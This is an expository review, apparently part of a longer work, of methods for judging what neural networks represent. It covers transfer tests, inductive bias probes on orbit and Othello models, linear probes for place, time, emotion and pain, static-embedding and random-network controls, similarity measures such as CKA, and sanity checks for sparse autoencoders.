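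| Model | Trained on B only | Trained on A, then B | Trained on C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5 without earlier language training | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 without earlier language training | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The last two rows show why good performance on a single task is weak evidence of abstraction. Those models scored over 98% on new examples of task A but learned almost nothing from it that helped with task B. The ordinary T5 also learned task A well before it could transfer what it had learned, reaching 90% of its final accuracy on A about 48,000 training steps before it reached the same point on B.

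Successful transfer shows that a model has learned something the two tasks share, but does not identify what. When An and colleagues changed only some of the rules in task A, training on it still helped with task B, though it helped less when they changed the rule for nesting sentences. So a model can benefit without learning the full set of rules. Task C rules out that T5 improved merely because it had trained on more sentences, but training on task C also taught T5 the reverse word order, which may have interfered with task B.

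The pigeons are another example of this, because they transferred to new icons by using variety. When the learning happens can also be a problem. In artificial grammar experiments, people can work out a pattern in new letters during the test, and T5 similarly had some training on task B before its test.

A failure to transfer can be equally ambiguous. When pigeons learned from icons shown one at a time, they scored only 57% on new icons at first. After learning a second set, they scored 73% on a third. The birds could learn something general, but not from one set of icons alone.

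### Testing a model by what it learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a trained model learns a new task from a few examples. Any small set of examples fits many possible rules, so every learner has to favour some over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. A model that has learned to describe planets by their positions, velocities and masses should readily learn other quantities that depend on them, such as force. The paper's test, called an *inductive bias probe*, uses only the model's outputs, unlike an ordinary probe.

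The simplest version has a walker on a line with five positions. A model is trained only on the walker's steps (left, right or stay) and learns to predict which steps could come next. Vafa and colleagues then labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, trained the model further on 100 labelled sequences, and tested how it labelled others. If the walker starts at position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that keeps track of position should give them the same label.

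They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The first measures whether the model treats sequences that end at the same position alike, and the second measures whether it tells different positions apart. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its next-step predictions were always legal.

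In the board game Othello, a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. A model needs only the set of legal moves to predict a legal move, so that set can stand in for the full board.

### Orbits and forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of each planet's next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (an R² above 0.9999). That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because repeating a planet's last position would already explain about 99.8% of the variation around its average position. But the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, so it had clearly learned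 a great deal about orbits.

They then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. First they trained the model further on the real solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points on each planet's orbit. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

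Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that best described its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

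Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one trained model, and if no short formula fits its predictions well, small differences between samples could easily change which formula the search picks. The poor predictions are stronger evidence than the strange formulas.

The comparison with the simpler method is also uneven. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no model could infer it from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two points from each test orbit, with their forces, in the training data. The problem doesn't affect the test on the real solar system, where they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. It matters less in another version of the experiment, in which the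 two bodies had similar masses and both moved. The model failed there too, so missing information about mass is unlikely to be the main reason for its failure.

The Othello scores raise a more general doubt about the method, because a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. Yet when both learned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores generally did better on such tasks, but in this comparison the scores do not reflect a large benefit of training. The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples. The trained transformer's second score was 0.36 with 10 examples, 0.62 with 100 and 0.85 with 500.

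A model may also be able to state a law but fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly failed to predict the remaining values. All three date from the first half of 2025 and could already state Newton's law, so their failure shows that they did not identify this as a case where it applied.

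### Kepler instead of Newton

The orbit model might also have learned a different abstraction from the one Vafa and colleagues tested. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by forces, and a model can predict a planet's position by continuing an ellipse.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the model had no information about which intervals were next to each other. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these symbols' embeddings only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

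Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the positions during training to make the models robust to their own small errors, and varied how many past positions each model received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation because they give the planet's position and velocity. The model given 100 positions nevertheless made more accurate predictions.

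Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-based model as a curve-fitter that effectively memorises its training data. That seems too harsh, since a model that fits an ellipse to an orbit it has never seen is using an abstraction, though not Newton's. Their simulations were simpler than the original ones, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the models use the probed quantities to predict the orbit.

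One behavioural test that could help is to suddenly push a planet onto a new orbit halfway through the sequence. A model that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions should make errors for some time afterwards, because many of those positions belong to the old orbit. A model that calculates forces from the latest positions should follow the new orbit almost at once.

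## Decoding human-meaningful properties from activations

Many other studies have used probes like those that recovered ellipses and forces from the orbit models. Researchers have decoded from language models' activations where cities are, when people died, what a character feels and whether a sentence describes pain, and they often conclude that the models represent these things. As with accuracy and response times, whether that conclusion is justified depends on what else could have produced the result.

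### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for location, researchers run thousands of place names through a model and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each name. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, this gives 4,096 numbers per name. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the matrix A holds the activations, with one row per place, and Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, then *ridge regression* finds the weights W that minimise

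‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. The solution is

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the probe uses only one activation, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for three places whose latitudes are 20 degrees below average, average, and 20 degrees above average. The weight is 40 / (2 + λ). With λ at 0, the weight is 20 and the probe fits all three places exactly. With λ at 2, the weight is 10 and the predictions move halfway back to the average. Researchers choose the λ that works best on training examples left out of the fit.

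They then score the probe on new places, usually by R². A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

For a yes-or-no property such as pain, researchers often use a simpler probe. They subtract the average activations for sentences without the property from the average for sentences with it, which gives a direction. They then score each new sentence by how far its activations lie along that direction. The AUC is the probability that a random sentence with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

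### Place, time, emotion and pain

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of 39,585 places and the year of death of 37,539 historical figures. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest, R² was 0.91 for new places and 0.84 for new people, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn a more coherent representation of the world, rather than only superficial statistics.

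In 2026, researchers at Anthropic made a similar claim about emotions. They found representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes. They did not claim that Claude feels emotions.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in the activations of 25 open models. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and 100 controls, most of which shared something with pain, such as fear or a harmless bodily sensation. Each sentence ended with "I feel:". The pain direction separated new pain sentences from controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model. The direction might have tracked injury instead of pain, so they also tried sentences about injuries that cause no pain. These scored well below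 the pain sentences along the direction, though above the other controls. The paper leaves open whether language models can suffer.

### What the probe itself learns

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn structure that the network lacks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes sorted words into 45 parts of speech. In a *control task*, they randomly assigned each word one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's label.

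A linear probe got 97.2% right on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it learned the random labels almost as well. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

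Researchers still use control tasks, and they choose the random labels based on what a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

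The probes can't have produced the Llama-2 results by memorising names, because Gurnee and Tegmark tested them on new names. But they pointed out another way a probe could supply the geography itself. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country but doesn't represent where the countries are. The probe could give the feature for France a weight equal to France's latitude, and do the same for every other country. It would then put each place near the centre of its country.

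To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time, then used it to predict where places in that country were. Each place's error was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of the probe's training, compared with 0.5 for random predictions. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned a spatial representation, since the model might instead have features for larger regions.

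### Static embeddings in place of activations

Neither control tests whether the information was already present in the words. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that small language models predicted city coordinates no better than static embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the paper covered only a few hundred cities and much smaller models, but they did not try static embeddings on their own data.

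Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kinds of probe as the original studies to static word embeddings. He represented each name or sentence by the average of its words' vectors, ignoring their order. The ranges for static embeddings cover GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText.

| Property | Measure | Static embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
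| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain, in freely worded sentences | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain, in sentences from a fixed template | AUC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Twelve emotions in stories | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no comparable figure |

Word use varies with geography, and a probe can use this variation even when the words don't refer to longitude. The GloVe vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

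The language models still did considerably better on places and dates. Barenholtz found that most of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. This sorting alone is enough to produce a very high R². Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would score 0.96. Knowing only the century of each death would be enough to score 1.00 after rounding, because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years.

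Barenholtz therefore measured how well each probe ordered places within the same country. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with the true order was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. On this full set of historical figures, no probe had a correlation above 0.12 within centuries. A real map or timeline should do better, but richer word associations could produce much the same pattern.

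I think the figures for places understate how much detail Llama-2 contains. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error mainly by getting countries right, possibly at the expense of the order of places within them. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static embeddings could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probes for places in the United States reached an R² of 0.80 on the same model, but knowing the state could account for much of that score, just as knowing the country does for the world.

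When Barenholtz also held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average coordinates of the missing places. This is a severe test, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate far to the west of most of its examples. The results for time were more favourable to the language models. When a whole period was missing, Llama-2 scored an R² of 0.19, while GloVe and Word2Vec scored below 0, a difference that can't be explained by sorting people into centuries seen in training.

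### Vectors for places instead of words

Averaging word vectors gives two places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude. On the same places, Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, scored 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90. For year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2 scored 0.82.

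The article vectors equalled Pythia on R², but their median error was 2,448 km, about twice Pythia's 1,192 km and more than three times Llama-2's 758 km. The comparison also favours the article vectors because they come with the identity of each place, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name. Their training text, Wikipedia, was also a source for the lists of places and people. Barenholtz treats the result as proof that associations can be enough for most of the decoding, once it is clear which place or person a name refers to.

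### Words that go with pain and emotion

The results for pain and emotion matter more for the argument, because the original studies had tried to rule out an explanation based on words. In Anthropic's study, Claude wrote stories about characters with a given emotion and was told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. But a story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife will contain many words that often appear near "desperate".

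Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most frequent emotion. Static vectors for the 12 emotion words scored 28% to 33% without learning from any stories. The stories evidently still contained vocabulary associated with each emotion, although the instructions forbade the word for it.

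For pain, an independent review tested simple keyword classifiers, found an AUC of at most 0.73, and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the models' success. Static embeddings reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, closing about half of the gap between the keyword classifiers and the models. They also scored painless injuries much lower than pain, so the models' success at separating the two is not evidence of anything beyond word associations.

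Tagliabue and colleagues showed that the overlap between a pain direction and directions for fear and negative emotion depends on how researchers build them. In an earlier version of their paper, they had argued that their direction was specific to pain because this overlap was small. But the controls included sentences about fear, so subtracting them removed much of what pain and fear have in common. When every direction used neutral sentences as its baseline, the average cosine between pain and fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. Static embeddings gave cosines between 0.54 and 0.61.

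The pain directions in every language model separated pain from intense positive experiences, while static embeddings did so only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. This is evidence that the models' directions reflect more than emotional intensity. However, word associations richer than those in static embeddings might also be enough to separate the two.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, which is far smaller and older than the models behind the strongest claims. Averaged vectors also ignore word order and represent "sharp" identically in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", so they probably underestimate what word associations can do. His comparison covers only decoding, but Anthropic and Tagliabue et al. also changed their models' behaviour by adding these directions to the activations, an effect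 that static embeddings can't explain.

### Probes trained on the wrong pictures

Probes for images have surrogates too, such as roads for cars and water for boats. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far such surrogates could take a probe. They used ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each one:

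1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it.
2. They collected 50 other pictures without a horse, say, that the probe wrongly classified as containing one.
3. They trained a second probe that treated these mistakes as its examples of horses.

The second probes were trained without any examples of their concept, but they classified new pictures correctly 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for a concept also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

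Some of that similarity comes from the design. The second probe's examples were selected using the first probe, and a picture that the first probe misclassifies as a horse may contain a cow, which does share features with horses. Still, an accuracy of 81% is much less impressive when a probe can reach 74% without any horses in its examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues visualised the ordinary probe for cars and found that it responded to roads and vegetation as well.

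### Decoding from random networks

Even a network that has learned nothing may allow accurate decoding. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a version of a known mathematical result. If a property varies smoothly enough with the input, and a network with random weights is wide enough, then a linear probe can almost certainly read the property from the network's activations to any desired accuracy. Each unit responds to the input in a different random way, so with enough units, some weighted sum of their responses will come close to the property, just as enough waves of different frequencies can add up to almost any curve.

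The random-network control matters most for properties that are visible in the input. An animal's position in a picture depends fairly smoothly on the pixels, but a city's latitude does not depend smoothly on the letters in its name. A probe trained on a random network's activations should therefore do poorly at locating cities it has not seen. For claims about Llama-2, static embeddings are the more relevant control.

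Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around and tries to predict the activations f(x) from the properties z(x):

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Here E is an average over inputs, and W and μ are the weights and constants that fit best. Suppose a network has 100 activations with equal variance, one of which equals the latitude while the other 99 are unrelated to it. An ordinary probe for latitude would score 1, but the reverse score would be 0.01.

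The maximum possible reverse score is usually below 1, since 12 properties can account for at most 12 dimensions of the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also divide the score by this maximum, which equals the share of the activations' variance that lies in their top 12 *principal components*, the 12 directions along which they vary most.

Their second test, *spectral concentration*, rescales the top components to equal variance and measures how well the properties predict them. The third tests whether a probe trained on pictures in one style still works on pictures in another.

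They first tried the tests in a simulation, where a small network received a scrambled version of two coordinates. An ordinary probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network once it was about 100 units wide, but the reverse score levelled off at about 0.2. They also trained networks with 1,024 units to report the coordinates. When training penalised large weights, the reverse score was 0.99, and the top two components held 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% in an untrained network. Without the penalty, the reverse score was 0.78. Ordinary probes worked perfectly in both cases, so networks that learn the same task equally well can have quite different representations.

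For a more realistic test, they drew scenes with four people and two animals in two visual styles, and decoded the 12 coordinates of their positions from DINOv3, a pretrained image model:

| Test | DINOv3 | Same network, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation between predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
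| The same correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

With a better choice of λ, the ordinary probe on the untrained network reached 0.66. Reporting only the 0.88 would therefore credit DINOv3's training with much that random weights could also provide. But training clearly helped, since the reverse score was about nine times as high, and the advantage over the untrained network was just as large when the style changed. Five other pretrained image models also had higher reverse scores than their untrained versions. On two standard sets of simpler images, however, probes decoded the properties better from pretrained models than from untrained ones, while the pretrained models' reverse scores were lower.

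A low reverse score shows that these properties do not dominate the representation, but the network may still encode them. A general-purpose model has many other things to represent, and among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the best ordinary score and the worst reverse score. A network may also encode a property faithfully along a curve, which would lower its score on these linear tests. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such curves in Llama-2-7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of artworks and American places.

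A property's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property took up far more of the variance in the activations just before the output. Keeping only the top two principal components left the easy property intact but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it.

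### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also compare two networks, or a network and a brain, without naming any property in advance. *Representational similarity analysis* does this by comparing the distances between activations for different inputs. Suppose the activations in one network are 1 unit apart for a cat and a dog, 4 for a cat and a car, and 5 for a dog and a car. In another network, the distances are 2, 7 and 9. The two lists correlate at more than 0.99, so the method rates the networks as very similar, even if they have different numbers of units.

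*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a popular relative that uses similarities instead of distances. If K and L are the two networks' tables of similarities, after subtracting the row and column averages, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

Two networks can get a high similarity score because of the images alone, since two photographs that are alike pixel by pixel will probably produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that this can mislead in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 images. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original trained network and a version trained further on similar images.

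They then used regression to remove from each network's table whatever the similarity of the raw images could predict. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. The correction helped in the early layers, but in the second half of the network the corrected score could hardly distinguish trained pairs from random ones. The correction is also incomplete, because pixel similarity only roughly measures what the images have in common.

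Easy properties also distort these comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of properties and compared them by the distances between each network's activations. Networks that had learned the same two hard properties looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy ones, so a researcher relying on this method would misjudge which networks had learned the same properties. The effect does not always occur, since in some image networks shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

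Even two networks that do exactly the same thing in nearly the same way can look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that encode a compass direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its activity is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or 0 if the cosine is negative. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, a stimulus to the north activates one neuron and a stimulus to the east activates another, so the similarity between the two activity patterns is 0. If all the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons, one of which responds to both stimuli, and the similarity is 0.5, even though both versions encode every direction perfectly.

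The same thing happened in networks that learned their own codes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. A network's performance had no clear relation to how its preferred angles were turned. But the more two networks differed in how their preferred angles were turned, the lower their CKA was, with a correlation of −0.91.

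The effect shrinks when there are more broadly tuned neurons. With 16 neurons of the same kind instead of four, turning them would change the similarity by at most about 0.025. The effect can return if each neuron responds to a narrower range, or if training leaves most of the neurons silent. The difference may also matter for some tasks, such as those where north has a special meaning. Cui and colleagues' correction cannot in general remove the effect, and researchers would usually need to know the symmetry in advance to design a measure that ignored it.

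## Human-readable labels for neurons and sparse features

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of, such as latitude or pain. They can instead break a model's activations into parts and then work out what each part means. The obvious parts are the network's individual units, or neurons, but many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction in its activations, with each neuron contributing to many directions.

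If that is right, researchers need a way to recover the directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (October 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

### How an autoencoder learns its features

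The autoencoder takes the activations x from one layer and calculates a strength z for every feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. This half of the network is the *encoder*. The *decoder* gives each feature j a direction dⱼ and rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b_dec.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

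‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activations perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, and the third rebuilds them perfectly by itself with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. For example, TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

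Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 500 million tokens of text. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations per layer, they used 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparisons. The loss does not depend on what a feature means or on whether Gemma uses it.

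### How a feature gets its label

With so many features, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues followed a standard procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to describe what they have in common, for example "sentiment terms".
3. Take 50 passages that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
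4. Give the description to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini and ask it to predict which of the 100 passages activate the feature.

The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5. A high score shows that the feature's activation correlates with a property of the text. Researchers make a further claim, about the model, when they say that it represents sentiment with this feature. They are then assuming that the feature's direction is part of how the model represents text, and isn't just useful to the autoencoder for reconstructing activations. If they also say that the model uses the feature, they assume that later layers respond to it.

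A feature may also correlate with something narrower than its label. Suppose that a feature responds only to watermelons and GPT-4o-mini labels it "fruit". The label will score close to 1 because all 50 activating passages mention a fruit and hardly any of the random ones do, even though the feature does not respond to apples or pears.

### Autoencoders with random parts

To test whether autoencoders recover the right features, Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, with the correct numbers of total and active features, and measured how much of the variance in the activations each explained.

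When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity in this setting, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding the rest.

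Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When all features were equally common, the same three autoencoders still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them matched only three of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. But they are a poor guide to what share of Gemma's features an autoencoder would find, because the test had one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the Gemma autoencoders.

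Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that kept some parts random:

- The *frozen decoder* gives every feature a random direction that never changes. Training can adjust only when each feature is active and how strongly.
- The *frozen encoder* does the reverse. Random numbers determine which inputs excite each feature most, and training can adjust only the threshold for activation and the feature's direction.
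- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but lets each one move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

They used two tests besides reconstruction and interpretability. *Sparse probing* picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, then measures how accurately a probe classifies texts using only that feature. *Causal editing* replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, Gemma outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages the edit's success at changing the intended fact and its success at leaving the others unchanged.

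| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

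The conclusion about the tests is reasonable, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline came close to the trained autoencoders on every test. The frozen decoder did best of the three baselines on sparse probing and worst on causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail at one half of the task and succeed completely at the other, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than making no edit. In a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51, so matching them there shows little. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

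The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any other direction, including that of a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 may be enough to do well on these tests. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with another direction, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. Learned directions are less able to explain these scores, though the encoder was still free to learn.

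The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for labels, because random numbers largely determine which passages activate each feature. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Similar passages produce similar activations in Gemma, so even a random direction tends to activate on passages that have something in common, much as a probe can decode properties from a random network.

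A more drastic test is to randomise the language model itself, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) did. Korznikov and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that autoencoders find features even where the model has learned no structure. But the text still has structure. A transformer with random weights gives each word its own vector, so a feature can respond to one word and receive an accurate label that describes the text but not anything the model learned in training.

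Defenders of autoencoders could reply that features work in groups, so no single feature needs to match a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tried to answer this by training probes on the best five features instead of one. They considered the remaining gap small, but in the Gemma layer shown in the table it grew from 0.03 to 0.05, which if anything slightly favours the defenders. They also point out that researchers label and adjust features one at a time, so a defence based on groups would not justify the labels. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

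### Thousands of features and one property

Large autoencoders also make it easy to find a matching feature by chance. Suppose a researcher has 100 sentences with sentiment ratings and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, none of which has anything to do with sentiment. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,640 features will correlate significantly with the ratings. In the earlier worked example, a system that ignored a property had a probability of only about 0.00002 of showing a correlation above 0.4 across 100 items. Among 32,768 features, the researcher should expect about one correlation that strong, positive or negative, and it would look convincing to anyone who saw only that feature.

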